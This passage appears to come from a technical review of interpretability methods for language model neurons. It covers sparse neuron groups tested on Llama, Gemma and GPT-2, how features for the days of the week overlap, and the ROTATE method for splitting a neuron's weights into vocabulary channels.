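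They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, with 100 to 400 features per layer. A language model described each feature from the texts that activated it, then wrote five new sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. The concept detection score is the logarithm of a ratio: the feature's average similarity to the tested model's activations on the fitting sentences, divided by its average similarity on the neutral ones.

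More than 75% of the features had positive scores. This is a weak test, because a similarity only 1% higher on matching sentences is enough for a positive score. The scores generally matched or exceeded those of public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and exceeded those of SAEs with the same number of latents trained on the same activations.

The scores were comparatively high in the first layer of Llama and GPT-2. Shafran and colleagues suggest that this is because first-layer activations have passed through fewer attention layers and therefore mix fewer concepts. As with OpenAI's scores, a simpler explanation may be that features tied to single words are easy to detect anywhere near the input. One of the Llama features, for example, responds to the word "resonate".

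They also added features to the model's activations while it generated text. The groups steered the text towards their concepts better than SAE latents did in every layer tested, and often as well as directions computed from labelled examples. Steering in early layers often produced the concept but made the text less fluent, because the change affected everything that later layers computed.

The days of the week show how groups combine. Features for different days shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had some neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, the researchers amplified each set separately and measured the change in the logits for the seven days:

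| Amplified neurons | Change for the matching day | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared core | +4.7 to +6.0 for all seven days | |

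Whether these features are orthogonal depends on how we define them. If "Monday" means the core plus Monday's own neurons, it overlaps with "Tuesday" because both contain the core. If the core and each day's own part have equal lengths, the cosine between two days is 0.5. But if the features are "day of the week" and "Monday in particular", they use different neurons and are exactly orthogonal in activation space. The two quotation-mark signals in the weight-sparse model could also count as orthogonal or not, depending on how we define the features.

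The small groups are partly a product of the method. If we rotate $A$, the factorisation without the sparsity step rotates $Z$ in the same way and leaves $Y$ unchanged. The neuron axes therefore matter only because the researchers require each feature to use few neurons. If this requirement worsened the approximation less for the original activations than for rotated ones, that would be evidence that the axes have a special role.

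The method also uses at most 400 features per layer, so it can't count a layer's features or find most of the word pairs that early neurons detect. It does show that a neuron can contribute to several related features without representing an arbitrary mixture, so polysemanticity is a matter of degree.

### Splitting one neuron into several channels

ROTATE, the method in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), breaks a single neuron into parts. It calculates the dot product of the neuron's read or write vector with the output vector of every token in the vocabulary. It then looks for vectors close to the original for which only a few tokens' dot products stand out.

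They measure this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and much higher when a few values are far from the rest. Suppose the vocabulary has 250,000 tokens, and a vector has a dot product of 1 with 25 related tokens and 0 with the others. The kurtosis of the dot products is about 10,000. For a vector that combines ten such groups, it is about 1,000, so searching for vectors with higher kurtosis tends to separate the groups.

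For a weight vector $w$, the method finds a rotated version $v$ that minimises

$$1 - \cos(w, v) - \lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(z)\big)$$

where $z$ holds the dot products of $v$ with all the tokens' output vectors and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. The result is a "vocabulary channel". The method then masks the tokens that contributed most and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. It needs no text, only the model's weights.

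Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons from each of four layers. One language model described each channel, and another wrote neutral texts and texts that matched the description. They called a channel faithful if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the neutral ones. To test completeness, which has a different meaning here than in the circuit tests, they gave a language model a text that strongly activates the neuron and asked it to choose the matching channel from five descriptions. As a baseline, they used the residual-stream SAE latents most aligned with the neuron's read vector.

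| Model and layer | Faithful: ROTATE | Better SAE baseline | Chance | Complete: ROTATE | Better SAE baseline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

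Layer 4 of Gemma is the only early layer in this comparison. ROTATE describes its neurons better than the SAE latents do, but more than half of the channels fail the faithfulness test. Avrahamy and colleagues suggest that early neurons may encode more distributed representations. High vocabulary kurtosis also develops mainly in the middle and final layers during training, so the vocabulary may be a poor guide to what early neurons do.

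The channels seem to have separate effects. Removing a channel from a neuron's write vector reduced the presence of that channel's tokens in text decoded from the vector by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel increased their presence by 14% to 24% on average, with large variation. On the input side, removing the channel most aligned with an input brought the neuron's activation close to zero, while removing others left it almost unchanged. Part of this input-side contrast follows from the method, because the researchers assign each input to the channel with which it has the largest dot product.

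These tests address the component claim more directly than the PCA of proximities did, because they measure whether one component of a neuron interferes with another. But they do not establish that the channels are orthogonal, because the method does not require them to be. Each channel is a rotated copy of the weight vector, and the method favors channels that stay close to that vector.

The channels also help describe what a neuron does when its activation is below its peak. In Llama, Avrahamy and colleagues combined each neuron's channels into one description and compared it with a description based on the texts that activate the neuron most. For texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, a language model selected the combined description in 63% to 69% of comparisons. This is consistent with the warning from the early-layer studies that examining only a neuron's strongest activations can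 hide its other responses.

The number of channels doesn't show how polysemantic a neuron is, because the researchers run 50 searches on every weight vector. A faceted neuron could yield as many channels as a polysemantic one, so someone has to decide whether the channels are facets of one feature.
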